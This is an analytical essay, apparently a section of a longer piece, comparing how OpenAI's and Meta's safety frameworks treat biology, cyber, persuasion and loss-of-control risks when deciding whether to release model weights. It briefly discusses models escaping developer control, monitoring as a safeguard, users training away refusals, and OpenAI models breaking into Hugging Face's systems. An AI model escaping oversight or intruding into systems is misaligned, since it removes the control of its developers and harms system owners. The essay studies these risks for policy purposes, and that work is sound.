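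For now, a combination of explanations fits the record best. Biology and cyber were on early lists because researchers could describe a clear route from a model to mass harm. Shared methods and government testing then made them the easiest risk categories for any company to adopt. The criteria for which risks to track mattered most in doubtful cases, where their wording happened to fit theft better than politics.

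### Why publishing weights matters for these risks

There is also a good reason for misuse risks in particular to affect whether a developer releases weights. Meta expects cyber, chemical and biological disasters to come mainly from misuse, but thinks loss of control may arise with any kind of deployment.

If Meta is right, withholding weights prevents much more harm in biology than in loss of control. An attacker who can't download a model has to get past its filters, but a model may escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company has used it. A company could therefore consider loss of control the greatest danger and still rely mainly on biology and cyber when deciding whether to release the weights. It would address loss of control through isolation and monitoring during training.

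Self-improvement is a partial exception at OpenAI. The only safeguard that a High rating in this category requires is security against theft of the weights, and publishing the weights would defeat it. On paper, this gives OpenAI a third reason to withhold a model's weights, although gpt-oss was far below the threshold.

Biology is a stronger reason than cyber for withholding weights permanently. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in June 2025 that biology safeguards need "near perfection", and that neither stopping 99% of misuse nor a failure rate of one in 100,000 would be enough (Fortune, 2025).

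If a hosted model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the model fails only once in 100,000 attempts, that person's chance falls to 0.1%. But if 1,000 people each try 100 times, the chance that at least one of them gets an answer is again about 63%. Although one answer may not be enough to make a weapon, a single successful attempt to make one could start a pandemic.

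Developers can use monitoring and account bans to limit the number of attempts only when they host the model. Users can train away an open model's refusals, so under Heidecke's standard of near perfection, no developer could rely on refusals to make such a model safe if it had crossed the biology threshold. Meta's example of an acceptable result, 80% safe answers, falls far short of that standard even for a hosted model.

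The case for delaying a release is stronger in cyber, because defenders can use the same model during the delay to find and repair flaws, and each repair protects everyone who installs it. Meta promises to study whether a capable model would help attackers or defenders more, and to consider giving software makers and security companies access first. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 followed similar reasoning. Early access for defenders is much less useful in biology, because society can't protect itself against a new disease in two weeks.

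### Monitoring can't cover published weights

Persuasion risk depends on misuse as much as biological and cyber risks do, so by Meta's reasoning it should be among the risks that publishing weights affects most. For persuasion, OpenAI relies on usage rules and monitoring, which work very differently once anyone can download the model.

Monitoring a hosted model is a good way to limit harm from persuasion. The damage from an influence campaign grows roughly with the number of people it reaches, so a company that shuts down 99% of a campaign prevents most of the harm. OpenAI similarly describes usage monitoring as a way to catch malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". This is a good reason to treat persuasion more leniently than biology, where a single failure may be disastrous.

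But the argument no longer holds when OpenAI publishes the weights. Monitoring was a reasonable substitute for testing before release because OpenAI could control a campaign's scale, and once the weights are public, it can no longer see or limit a campaign.

OpenAI's rules don't adjust for this. Version 2 calls for fine-tuning models during testing when the company plans to release their weights, but only in the tracked categories. In its 2026 compliance document, OpenAI promises to consider a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards, but doesn't explain what would replace monitoring, its main safeguard against manipulation, once the weights are released.

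Some oversight remains. OpenAI also looks for incidents outside its own services, so it might recognise a campaign from what appears on social media and warn the platform, which could delete the accounts. Meta can do more because it runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where many such campaigns would take place. It can remove fake accounts there regardless of which model wrote their posts.

This is the most practical version of OpenAI's claim that society has to solve much of the problem. It works best against public posts that many people can see and report, and much less well against a private chatbot built from an open model, because there may be no platform monitoring the conversation.

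### The severity reply

OpenAI could answer that the lack of monitoring matters only if persuasion can cause severe harm. Harm from a political campaign is harder to control when nobody monitors it, but the campaign is still unlikely to kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This is OpenAI's best reply, and the 2026 experiments do not refute it. Even so, the likely scale of harm depends on how the model is released. A group using a hosted model must avoid detection, which limits the size of its campaign. With an open model, the group is limited mainly by computing power and its ability to reach an audience. The same risk could therefore fall below the severity threshold for a hosted model but above it for an open one.

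OpenAI chooses its tracked categories once for all its models, so they can't reflect this difference. Meta already lets a model's rating depend on how it plans to release the model. OpenAI could similarly assess persuasion only for models whose weights it plans to publish. This would add no work to most of its releases and would cover those where its current safeguards are weakest.

The severity reply also depends on what counts as harm. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's concerns about persuasion were "mundane and reversible", but he did not expect the threat to stay that way. People who count damage to democracy as severe will reject the reply whatever the death toll, and no experiment can resolve that disagreement because it is about values.

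### The reply that persuasive open models already exist

A developer might also argue that withholding the weights of another persuasive model would achieve little. By February 2026 the strongest open models were less than a year behind the strongest closed ones, so people can probably already download models at least as persuasive as GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated Medium for persuasion in 2024. This is an inference from the open models' general ability, since few developers publish comparable persuasion scores for them.

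This argument may well be right about a particular release, since publishing a model that is no more persuasive than several public ones probably changes little. But the developer has to test the model to know how persuasive it is, and OpenAI published no such test for gpt-oss. A more persuasive model, or one that is much cheaper to run, could still add to the danger.

The argument is a weaker reason to leave persuasion off the list altogether, because OpenAI and Meta now both judge whether a harm is net new by comparison with a world without such models.

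If existing open models made it unnecessary to test gpt-oss for persuasion, they would also have made the biology tests unnecessary, because capable open models with some biological knowledge were already public. OpenAI still ran the biology tests and compared gpt-oss with those models. The same procedure would work for persuasion.

### Is biology over-weighted?

The argument for putting biology first is that its worst outcome could be so severe. For this reason, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones and uses the results as an indicator for both. In June 2025, OpenAI expected its next models to increase the danger significantly, and Fortune reported that they might help people with no scientific background.

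Sceptics can point out that the evidence of danger comes mostly from tests. The first models that Anthropic and OpenAI released under stricter biology safeguards had not been shown to give dangerous help. But in cybersecurity, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Meta keeps nuclear weapons off its main list because of physical barriers, which also matter in biology. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a model's high score on a biology exam shows only part of the risk. Meta says it may take such barriers into account when it rates a model. However, governments guard fissile material much more closely than most laboratory supplies.

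Caution also hinders useful research, because the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines and treatments. A company that hosts its model can give trusted researchers fuller access, which Meta says could bring many benefits. But if the company withholds the weights, scientists who can't get that access, or can't send their data to an outside company, lose more than those at well-connected institutions.

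OpenAI responds to the lack of real cases by arguing that a company may need strong safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". That is reasonable for an irreversible catastrophe, but it does not show how likely the catastrophe is. If publishing a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a pandemic that kills 5 million people, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths, and few benefits would justify the release. If the chance were 1 in a million, the expected toll would be 5 deaths, and the benefits to medicine might easily be greater.

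Both sides can accept the figure of 5 million and still disagree, because the frameworks don't estimate the probability. The sceptics' evidence is a good reason to study that probability and to pay more attention to risks that are already causing damage. It is a weaker reason to stop treating biology as grounds for withholding weights, because a developer that was wrong could not recall the weights after releasing them.
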